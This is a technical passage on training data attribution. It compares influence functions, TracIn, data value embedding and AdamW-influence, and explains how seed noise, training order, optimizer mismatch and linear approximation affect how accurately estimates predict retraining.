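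In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across runs with different shuffles. The influence function's formula doesn't include training order, but it uses the final parameters, which vary from run to run.

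Whether this variation is an error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the distinction precise. Let $f$ be the query loss after training on some altered dataset, and let $\hat f$ be a method's prediction of it. The loss $f$ varies with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

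$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, because the data alone do not determine how a particular run will turn out. If the seed is fixed, $f$ has only one value and the second term disappears. The task is then to predict how this particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. Averaging such predictions over many seeds gives a prediction for the learning algorithm in general.

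Like TracIn, TSLOO concerns a single run, but it measures an example's effect through to the end of training. A score can therefore be specific to one run without being limited to immediate effects. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) observes that run-specific methods all allow an example's influence to depend on when training used it.

Averages can hide differences that matter for a decision. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the other raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should probably remove the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best might prefer to remove the second.

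One proposal is to measure influence by how easily one could tell training runs that include an example from runs that don't. To avoid hundreds of retrainings, the proposed algorithm estimates this from gradient dot products at the steps of a single run, so, like TracIn, it relies on immediate effects.

### How seed noise limits the removal test

Averaging leave-one-out effects over enough seeds takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small on only 1,024 passages and measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages individually. It used 50 seeds and kept the starting parameters and batches the same within each comparison. This took 2,550 training runs, and testing all 1,024 passages the same way would have taken 51,250.

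With fewer runs, noise can make a good method look useless. Bae and colleagues found that LDS dropped sharply when each subset left out only a single example. For a small network trained on data about concrete, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found a correlation close to zero between predicted and measured outputs after single removals. But when the researchers compared averages over very many seeds, the predictions matched the measurements rather well. They chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets independently, so the match didn't depend on pairing similar runs.

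We can calculate how far noise limits the LDS. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in query loss caused by the seed, divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset, and let $k$ be the number of models trained on each subset. If the losses are normally distributed, a method that predicts every subset's average loss perfectly can expect a Spearman correlation of only

$$\frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1 + \lambda/k}}\right)$$

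If the seed causes four times as much variance as the data, this limit is 0.43 with one model per subset and 0.73 with five. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore come from a nearly perfect method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses repeated retraining to estimate the noise and correct the LDS for it.

Noisy removal tests may understate how well TracIn's scores predict retraining, but noise doesn't explain the gap between 0.375 and 0.0059 in the four-step run, which involves no randomness.

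### Choosing a measure

For debugging a training run, the step-by-step record is often the right tool. If the loss on an important query suddenly rises at step 40,000, idealised TracIn or In-Run Data Shapley can show which examples in that batch pushed it up. Later steps may have undone the harm, so to find out whether those examples still affect the finished model, we have to ask how it would differ if they had been removed from training.

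The question is harder when the aim is to credit the owners of training text. Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue that these owners may deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. As evidence, they take a Wikipedia passage about a band and score it against stories about musicians that share its topic but hardly any of its wording. In-Run Data Shapley ranked the passage about 146th on average out of roughly 320,000, while a search based on shared words ranked it about 20,900th. This suggests that training on the passage helped the model with such stories at the time. Deleting it might still change nothing, because other passages about musicians could teach the same things, and anyone designing a payment scheme has to decide whether that matters. If the owners of identical works should be paid equally, scores from one run are unsuitable, because the random order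 of the data could make one work's score 64 times the other's. Shapley values from retraining avoid this problem, and averaging step-by-step scores over several shuffles reduces it.

Predicting the effect of deleting a group of examples requires estimating the effect of removing the whole group. If a new model will be trained without the data, this effect should be averaged over seeds, since the new run will have a different seed. To test whether a model already in use would have behaved differently without a certain document, the counterfactual run should keep the original seed.

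## Does it matter when in training an example is seen?

In the four-step run, dropping any one step had the same effect on the final model, because the early steps made larger changes but those changes also faded more. In a real network, the differences in size and fading need not cancel out. Finding out whether early or late examples have more effect on the final model requires long-run estimates for examples from every part of a run. Wang and colleagues developed a way to compute these estimates for language models.

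### Storing each example's long-run effect

The backward algorithm of Hara and colleagues needs a separate pass through the run for each query. Wang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the unrolled formula in two. The query appears only in its gradient at the final model. The rest depends on training alone, and they call it the data value embedding of $z$:

$$e_s(z) = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, P_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

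Here $P_s$ is the propagation product, so the embedding estimates how the final parameters would shift if $z$ were dropped at step $s$. With the embeddings stored for every example, computing an example's score for any query takes a single dot product, $\nabla \ell(\theta_T, q) \cdot e_s(z)$.

The propagation product contains the Hessian of every later step. Writing $g_t(z')$ for the gradient of example $z'$ at step $t$, Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with an average of outer products:

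$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{z' \in B_t} g_t(z')\, g_t(z')^{\top}$$

They justify this for cross-entropy, the loss that language models and most classifiers use. Its exact Hessian is the outer product minus a term containing the second derivative of the probability the model gives the right answer. The approximation drops that term, so no second derivatives remain. But a sum of outer products never curves downward, so the approximation leaves out the downward curvature that makes two runs drift apart.

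With this substitution, each embedding depends only on gradients and on the embeddings of later examples:

$$e_s(z) = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|} \Big[ g_s(z) - \sum_{t > s} \sum_{z' \in B_t} \big(g_t(z') \cdot g_s(z)\big)\, e_t(z') \Big]$$

Comparing every pair of examples would take far too long, so the program works backward from the last step and summarises all later training in one matrix $M$, which starts at zero:

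1. For each example in the current batch, compute $e = \frac{\eta}{|B|}(g - Mg)$ and store it.
2. Add $e\,g^{\top}$ to $M$ for each of those examples.
3. Go back one step and repeat.

$M$ has a row and a column for every parameter, making it impossibly large for a language model. Wang and colleagues therefore compress each layer's gradients to 1,024 numbers and keep a separate $M$ for each layer. These separate matrices leave out curvature that links parameters in different layers, so an effect can't pass between layers as it passed from the room weight to the area weight in the house-price example.

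### Saturation by later examples

Later data can reduce an earlier example's influence. Suppose each batch holds one example, the learning rate is 0.5, and an early example with gradient (1, 0) is followed by one more example.

| Gradient of the later example | Dot product with the early gradient | Embedding of the early example |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), unrelated | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly similar | 0.6 | (0.41, −0.12) |
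| (1, 0), identical | 1 | (0.25, 0) |
| (−1, 0), opposite | −1 | (0.25, 0) |

A later, unrelated example leaves the early example's effect unchanged, but an identical one halves it, and a second identical one would halve it again. Wang and colleagues call this weakening saturation. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a model learned earlier, saturation leaves the model's knowledge in place.

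The influence score alone, however, can't distinguish saturation from forgetting. In the last row, an example that pushes the model the opposite way erases as much influence as an identical one, because reversing a gradient's sign leaves its outer product unchanged. This can happen without the approximation too. In logistic regression, even the exact Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so at the same parameters a later copy with the wrong label erases as much as a correct copy. To distinguish the two, one has to check the query loss, which stays low under saturation and rises under forgetting.

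### Accuracy and cost

Wang and colleagues checked the embeddings against real replays of training on a small MNIST network with 128 hidden units, trained by plain SGD on a tenth of the images. For 100 random images, the estimates correlated strongly with the true effects, while the influence function's scores had almost no correlation with them. On a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the Spearman correlation was 0.818 for dropping an image from the last epoch only and 0.682 for dropping it from all ten. The last-epoch test is easier because the effect has less than an epoch to change.

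These tests used full gradients and SGD, whereas the language-model experiments used compressed gradients and AdamW, so they support the formula more than its use on language models. In practical tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled, the embeddings found wrong labels about as well as the influence function (an AUC of 0.667 against 0.654), but less well than a method based on nearest neighbours (0.760). They were better than every other method tested at choosing training images. A classifier trained on the top-ranked fifth reached 39.1% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for a random fifth.

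Wang and colleagues compared the computing resources needed by their method and by LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the influence function that also compresses gradients. They used Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, and one A100 processor.

| | LoGRA | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Examples processed per second after training | 41.6 | 667.5 |
| Peak processor memory after training | 63.6 GB | 0.84 GB |
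| Peak processor memory while saving gradients during training | None needed | 64.6 GB |
| Disk space | 170 GB | 171 GB |

LoGRA computes a new gradient for every training example at the final model, which takes about as much work as another epoch. The embedding method is 16 times faster because it reuses gradients saved during training. This comparison leaves out the work of saving them, which Wang and colleagues overlap with training to avoid delay. Someone who didn't save the gradients would have to replay the run or approximate it from checkpoints.

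### Three phases in a pretraining run

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and used the loss on separate Pile text as the query. They averaged the influence scores in each batch and divided by the learning rate at that step. Influence was very high briefly at the start, while the loss fell quickly. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually.

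They explain this by the length of an example's gradient and the number of steps that follow it. Suppose an early gradient has length 4, all later ones have length 1, and each step keeps 99% of any earlier effect. After 100 further steps, the early example has an effect of 1.46, one from halfway through has 0.61, and the latest has 1. The early example has lost the most, but its effect is still the largest because its gradient was so much longer. The later examples have gradients of equal length, so those with fewer steps after them have larger effects.

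The same arithmetic suggests that the early peak could depend on the length of the run. After 300 further steps, the early example's effect would be only 0.2. A large network won't behave so simply, because part of an early update lies in directions that later batches barely change, and that part lasts. Still, results from 1% of the Pile may not apply to much longer training.

The timing of a training example can change its influence ranking. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used a copy of one training passage, about a military video game, as the query. After the first epoch, the video-game passage ranked as less influential than one about the history of war, even though it matched the query exactly, because it had appeared during the low phase. After the second and third epochs, it ranked first.

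The three phases also appeared when they trained GPT-2 from scratch on the Pile sample and on the Wikipedia articles. The late rise is not a general feature of training, though, because it was absent when they continued training an existing GPT-2 on the Pile sample. It did appear when they continued training on the Wikipedia articles, and they suggest this was probably because three epochs on a small dataset led to overfitting.

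### Choosing data early and late

If the low phase matters little, selecting data carefully during it should bring little improvement. To test this, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many candidate examples as each batch needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched the direction of a validation batch's gradient. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout training. Selecting in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement, and they report that it cut the extra computation by more than a factor of five.

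Those numbers are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues describe 2,000 steps as less than 4% of training, which implies a run of more than 50,000 steps. Selecting after step 20,000 would then cover most of the run, and the saving would be far less than fivefold. If selection was active for most of the run, it is not surprising that it gave 96% of the benefit. The result for the first 2,000 steps is more informative, since selecting during a small part of training produced half the gain. Selecting for 2,000 steps in the middle would show whether the timing was responsible.

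### What dividing by the learning rate hides

An example's actual effect is proportional to the learning rate at its step, but the three-phase curve divides that rate out. In the Pythia run, the learning rate rose from a low value for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If the rise was linear, the rate at step 100 was a twentieth of its peak, so a batch there had a twentieth of the effect of a batch at the peak with the same normalised score. Dividing by the learning rate makes it easier to compare how well effects persist, but it exaggerates the influence of data seen when the rate was low, near the start and end of the run.

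AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, and the program also capped the length of the overall gradient. Long gradients early in training therefore didn't produce equally long steps, which also casts doubt on the explanation for the early peak, because it assumes they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use SGD formulas as a stand-in for Adam, and Deng and colleagues later found that such formulas rank examples less accurately when the model was trained with AdamW.

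Experiments that move the same data to different points in training avoid both problems, because they measure the finished model directly. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model for each learning-rate schedule. Each copy received the same code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, placing this text before the drop worked best.

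The best position was where the final model had the lowest loss on the batches it had trained on. Bergsma and colleagues could predict this position from the learning rate and weight decay. Stronger weight decay erases old updates faster, so it moves the best position later. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the loss was lowest on batches shortly before the end of training, a pattern that *Straight to Zero* (2025) also reports. The final model did about as well on early batches as on text it had never seen, so there was no sign of an early peak. However, this comparison measures the model's memory of particular text, and early batches may shape a model in other ways.

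*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows the role of the learning rate most clearly. In one experiment, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a tenth of which were mathematics. Placing all the mathematics at the end gave the lowest loss on mathematics when the learning rate was constant, but when the learning rate fell throughout, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss. The same reversal appeared with other amounts of mathematics and with a different type of network.

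The result with a constant learning rate agrees with the late rise that Wang and colleagues found, since fewer steps came after the mathematics to weaken its effect. When the rate falls, late data keeps more of its effect but moves the parameters less to begin with. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only towards the end.

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) also gives evidence that early data has lasting effects. Models with up to a billion parameters learned English less well after spending the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish instead. But half of training is far longer than the early phase in the Pythia run, so this result doesn't confirm a peak in the first few thousand steps.

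### Other ways to measure timing

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in much longer runs. They scored examples from the original Pythia runs by how much each one moved the parameters towards their final values. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score started low, peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then fell. Near the end, 8% to 10% of examples moved the parameters away from their final values.

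This conflicts less with the three phases than it seems to. With $\theta_T$ as the final parameters, the score of a step is the fall in squared distance:

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T - \theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

Adding this up over the run gives the full squared distance from start to finish, as TracIn's idealised scores add up to the full fall in loss. The score therefore measures immediate progress, not how an example's effect carries through later steps. In the four-step run, the first step would score 0.6875, 176 times the last step's 0.0039, although dropping either one has the same effect on the final model. Late steps score low partly because little distance remains, and the falling learning rate lowers their scores further.

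Nishida and colleagues also found that literature moved the parameters towards their final values more strongly early in training, while text on science and computing did so later. TracIn-style scores for the loss on particular subjects didn't consistently show this pattern, so the best time to train on a kind of text may depend on the query.

A training example can switch from helping a query to hurting it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows during the first stage, since both are animals, but hurt while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The effect of retraining without "dog" followed the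 same pattern. Removing examples for only a short period changed the loss most when the removal coincided with the predicted peak in influence.

They found similar changes in Pythia models. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to influence one another more strongly after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other early in training and hurt each other later. These measurements are of the model at each checkpoint rather than the finished model, so they don't test the three phases directly. But they show that averaging over all text can hide the fact that influence peaks at different times for different skills. A sum over the whole run, as in TracIn, can also hide an example's role if its early help and later harm cancel out.

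### Attributing behaviour to a whole stage

Developers often build a model in stages, such as pretraining followed by several rounds of fine-tuning, and may want to know which stage caused a fault. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's performance and what it would have been if training had skipped every update in that stage.

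Their method estimates the effect of each step and adds up the results. It resembles data value embedding but also accounts for weight decay and momentum (a running total of past gradients that helps set the next step). Skipping a step changes both the parameters and this running total, so the method carries both changes forward. Cutting the learning rate tenfold partway through one run reduced the later scores. This is expected because the scores are not divided by the learning rate.

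Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining without one of three stages. They also tested a version of data value embedding that sums its scores over a stage. The table gives each method's correlation with the retraining results, with data value embedding first and their own method second.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.84 |
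| Online comments | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.74 |

Accounting for momentum and weight decay usually helped. But each correlation compares results across test examples for a single stage. A high value shows that the method can identify which test examples the stage helped most, but not that it divides credit correctly between stages.

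Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly on the photographs, where hair colour is linked to gender. They divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each stage increased a hair-colour classifier's response to gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages weakened that response, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage strengthened it.

They also derived an upper limit on the estimate's error. This limit grows exponentially with the learning rate and the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, so early stages should be the hardest to attribute. The measured correlations follow this pattern for the faces and comments but not for the X-rays, where the correlation was higher for the first stage than for the last. The early peak in the Pythia run falls in the part of training where errors in such estimates have the most steps to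 build up.

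## Why do estimates that follow the whole run also go wrong?

SGD-influence and data value embedding follow an example's effect to the end of training, so they include the later steps that TracIn ignores. But they use a formula to estimate the effect of each later step, which can add an error every time. Deng and colleagues compared such estimates with real replayed runs and sorted the errors by cause.

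"Config-level" errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure. The training log supplies the batches and learning rates, but most formulas assume SGD, while most models are trained with AdamW. "Algorithm-level" errors come from approximations, mainly treating the effect of a small change as linear. "System-level" errors come from the hardware, because computers round numbers and graphics processors may add them in a different order each time. They were small in these experiments, and they affect real retraining too.

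### Why AdamW breaks the SGD formula

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. If $g_t$ is the batch's gradient at step $t$, then

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

and the parameters move to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \left( \lambda\,\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{c + \sqrt{\hat v_t}} \right)$$

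The squaring, square root and division apply to each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Under SGD, removing an example from a batch only removes that example's gradient from the step. AdamW's step, however, is not a sum of separate contributions from each example. For example, a run might have one parameter, no weight decay, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. In its first two steps, the first batch has a gradient of 2, half of it from $z$, and the second has a gradient of 1 whatever the parameter's value.

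| | Gradients | First step | Second step | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With $z$ | 2, then 1 | $-\eta$ | $-0.94\eta$ | $-1.94\eta$ |
| Without $z$ | 1, then 1 | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ | $-2\eta$ |

On the first step, AdamW divides the gradient by its own size, so the parameter moves by $\eta$ whether or not $z$ is in the batch. On the second step, the large first gradient is still in both averages, and on balance it shortens the step. The SGD formula estimates that $z$ moved the parameter down by $\eta$. But $z$ actually reduced the downward movement by $0.06\eta$, so the estimate is about 16 times too large and has the wrong sign.

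One-step scores have the same problem. Ding and colleagues found that scores based on SGD correlated poorly with true one-step contributions when training used Adam. However, their paper gives two correlations, about 0.11 and about 0.74, perhaps from different experiments.

AdamW's running averages also delay an example's effect. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, compared pairs of training runs that differed at a single step. In simulations with simple bowl-shaped losses, they changed only the parameters, only the average gradient or only the average squared gradient. The resulting changes in loss peaked about 6, 16 and 26 steps later, respectively.

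### Following a change through both averages

To handle this, Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence. It removes $z$ from the batch's gradient, which shifts the parameters and both averages, and then follows all three shifts. Let $\delta_t$ be the estimated difference in parameters between the run without $z$ and the real run, and let $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ be the differences in the two averages. At each later step,

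$$\mu_t = \beta_1 \mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, H_t \delta_t$$

$$\nu_t = \beta_2 \nu_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t \odot (H_t \delta_t)$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta_t - \eta_t \left( \frac{\hat\mu_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c} - \frac{\hat m_t \odot \hat\nu_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c)^2} \right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. As in the SGD formula, a shift in the parameters changes the gradient by $H_t\delta_t$. That change enters both averages and keeps affecting the parameters while it fades from them. Without the averages, the scaling and the weight decay, these equations reduce to the familiar factor $I - \eta_t H_t$.

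Like data value embedding, the method works backward and scores every training example in one pass. It needs about three times the memory and computation because its summary matrix must cover both averages as well as the parameters.

Compressing the gradients is also harder with AdamW. Random projection mixes all the parameters together, but AdamW scales each one separately, so the mixed numbers no longer contain the separate values the formula needs. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, and for language models they average the scores from ten subsets. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) reports that projection noticeably reduces the accuracy of data value embedding even with the SGD formula.

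### What matching the optimizer achieves

The table shows Spearman correlations between estimated and true TSLOO effects for models trained with AdamW. The SGD estimates use the method behind data value embedding.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
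| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every case. To check that this came from matching the optimizer, Deng and colleagues also trained the MNIST networks with SGD, and the SGD formula then did better. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula reached 0.707, compared with 0.047 for AdamW-influence.

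However, these runs were very short. Judging by the dataset and batch sizes, the MNIST networks trained for 78 steps, Llama for 64 and GPT-2 for 48. AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ each MNIST parameter moved less than about 0.001 in total. The estimates were therefore most accurate when the network had hardly changed. At $10^{-3}$, a common learning rate for small networks, even the estimates that used the correct optimizer had a correlation of only 0.205.

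The Llama run also ended before the learning rate had finished its planned 100-step rise, which complicates the test. Another complication is that training capped the length of the gradient. The AdamW-influence equations leave out this cap, so they may still not fully match the training procedure.

### Where the linear approximation fails

On the fully connected MNIST network, most of the error that remained after matching the optimizer came from estimating how the final parameters would change, and little came from converting that change into a change in query loss. Deng and colleagues attribute this error to the linear approximation, but their estimates also replace the Hessian with outer products, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

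A linear estimate can fail completely even with the exact Hessian. Suppose the step on $z$ moves $\theta$ from −0.05 to 0.05, and all later training uses the loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. After 100 more steps of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, the real run ends at 1, while the run without $z$ ends at −1.

If the query loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, dropping $z$ raises it from 0 to 2. The unrolled estimate of this change is almost zero because it uses only the curvature along the real run, where small differences first grow near the ridge and then die out in the valley at 1. The calculation does not account for the other valley. TracIn's idealised score of 0.1 is also far too small, but it has the right sign and is closer to the true change than the unrolled estimate.

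Errors from the linear approximation are usually less dramatic. At each later step, the estimate assumes that the gradient changes in proportion to the difference between the two runs. The learning rate determines how much of the resulting error enters the parameters, and each step adds more. For the fully connected MNIST network, the correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.948 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ to 0.043 at $10^{-2}$. When Deng and colleagues ranked examples within a single batch, the rankings were almost perfect for the last few batches at all three learning rates they tested, but worse for earlier batches.

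The GPT-2 results show how learning rate and run length combine. Deng and colleagues trained on either 512 or 1,024 blocks of text, each 256 tokens long, for three epochs, which took 48 or 96 steps.

| Learning rate | Correlation after 48 steps | Correlation after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.672 | 0.327 |

Doubling the number of steps barely changed the correlation at the lowest learning rate but halved it at the highest. The longer runs also used twice as much text, and each test covered only 50 training examples, so run length may not explain the whole drop.

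Liu and Li derived an exact expression for how these errors build up. Each step adds a new error, and the matrices that carry the example's effect forward also carry forward the errors from earlier steps. If later training amplifies an early effect, it can also amplify the early errors.

They also found that the errors depend on the activation function, the simple function a network applies between layers. With a smooth activation called GELU, halving the initial change cut the error to about a quarter, even 12 steps later, as we would expect if the neglected terms were mainly quadratic. The more common ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so its slope jumps at zero. With ReLU, halving the change also quartered the error after one step, but after 12 steps it cut the error by only slightly more than half. By then, some ReLU units were on in one run and off in the other, which a formula based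 on the real run's slopes can't account for.

### Estimating the error without retraining

Measuring an estimate's error normally takes a replay of the run, which the estimate was supposed to avoid. Deng and colleagues derived a cheaper indicator from the terms that the linear approximation drops. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the neglected part of the update has a size of roughly

$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t \left( \frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t \delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}} \right)$$

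The first term arises with any optimizer, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The second arises because Adam squares the gradients. The error proxy is the sum of these amounts over the later steps, and computing it takes one extra Hessian product per step.

On the two MNIST networks, each trained at two learning rates, the proxy's rank correlation with the true error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89, with all 4,992 training images included in each test. The proxy can therefore show which estimates probably have large errors, but it can't correct them because it doesn't show the direction of the error.

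The high correlations may also overstate how useful the proxy is. Both terms grow with the square of the estimated change, and examples with large effects tend to have large errors anyway. An error of 0.01 matters little for an effect of 1 but a lot for an effect of 0.005, and the test doesn't show whether the proxy can be used to distinguish such cases.

### Why two error bounds disagree about long runs

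Two theorems about SGD seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the error grows with the length of the run. Both assume that no gradient is longer than $G$ and that the Hessian changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Hara and colleagues also assume that the curvature is at most $\Lambda$ everywhere and that the learning rate is constant, at about $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ steps. They prove that the error in the estimated change to the final parameters is at most

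$$\frac{\gamma^2 T G^2 L}{\Lambda}\; e^{O(\gamma \Lambda \sqrt{T})}$$

which grows exponentially in the square root of the number of steps. The bound that Wang and colleagues derive doesn't contain $T$ at all:

$$\frac{32}{3}\, G^2 C^3 L\, e^{C\Lambda}$$

The difference comes mainly from the learning rates. If the curvature is at most $\Lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ can multiply an existing error by up to $1 + \eta\Lambda$. Over many steps, these factors multiply to at most $e^{\Lambda S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates. The theorem of Hara and colleagues uses $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, so $S = \gamma\sqrt{T}$, and longer runs allow the error to grow more.

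Wang and colleagues assume a learning rate of $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps. These rates sum to at most $2C$ however long the run is, because longer runs take smaller steps. Wang and colleagues also assume that the curvature shrinks to at most $\Lambda/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, on the grounds that the loss often flattens as training settles.

Extending a run from 10,000 steps to a million raises the sum of the learning rates from $100\gamma$ to $1{,}000\gamma$ in the first theorem and leaves it below $2C$ in the second. With a typical cosine schedule and a fixed peak, the sum grows a hundredfold, in proportion to the number of steps. Wang and colleagues used a cosine schedule for their Pythia run, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

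Even where the theorem of Wang and colleagues applies, it doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Under their assumptions, the immediate effect on the parameters of using an example at step $s$ is at most $CG/\sqrt{Ts}$. This limit shrinks as the run gets longer, but the bound on the error stays the same, so the error could be many times larger than the effect without contradicting the theorem.

The exponential bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that estimates must fail in long runs either. For losses that curve upward in every direction, Hara and colleagues prove that the error fades as training continues if the learning rate is small enough. But the effect being estimated fades too, and their bound on the error is larger than the largest effect the formula could estimate, so we can conclude little from their result about how accurately the method ranks examples.

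### Examples that appear in several epochs

Estimating the effect of leaving an example out of every epoch introduces another error. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, point out that Hara and colleagues add up separate estimates for each appearance, which ignores how the omissions affect one another. This error doesn't affect a TSLOO, which drops only one appearance.

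Suppose every batch contains two identical examples, A and B, each with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5, and after ten steps $\theta$ reaches 0.999. If A is removed and the summed gradient is still divided by two, $\theta$ reaches only 0.944, a drop of 0.055. Adding up the separate estimates for each step gives a drop of only 0.005, about an eleventh of the true figure.

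The sum is too small because it multiplies each earlier difference by 0.5 at every later step, as if both A and B were still pulling the parameter towards 1. With A gone, only B does so, and the correct factor is 0.75. Shi and colleagues fix this by taking the missing example's own curvature out of the Hessian whenever its batch comes round again:

$$I - \eta_t H_t + \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, \nabla^2 \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

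For A and B, this gives exactly the right answer. The correction is proportional to $1/|B_t|$, so it matters most when batches are small and training lasts many epochs.

Shi and colleagues tested the correction on the same kinds of data that Hara and colleagues used, with 400 training examples and 20 runs. The table shows Kendall's tau between estimated and true changes in validation loss for small neural networks.

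| Data | Sum of separate estimates | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.406 | 0.422 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| MNIST ones and sevens | 0.401 | 0.406 |

These gains are small, so treating repeated appearances separately was not the main source of error here. The paper reports an average improvement of 38% with noise added to the inputs, but much of that comes from one case where tau rose from 0.05 to 0.11. The correction helped more in longer training, where it roughly halved the typical error for neural networks.

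The method also needs much more computation, because each example now has its own sequence of matrices and a single backward pass can no longer serve all of them. With $n$ training examples, it needs about $n$ times as many Hessian products, or about 400 times as many in these tests. The bound that Shi and colleagues prove for neural networks is smaller than the one for the uncorrected sum, but it still grows exponentially in the square root of the number of steps.

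### How far ahead to follow an effect

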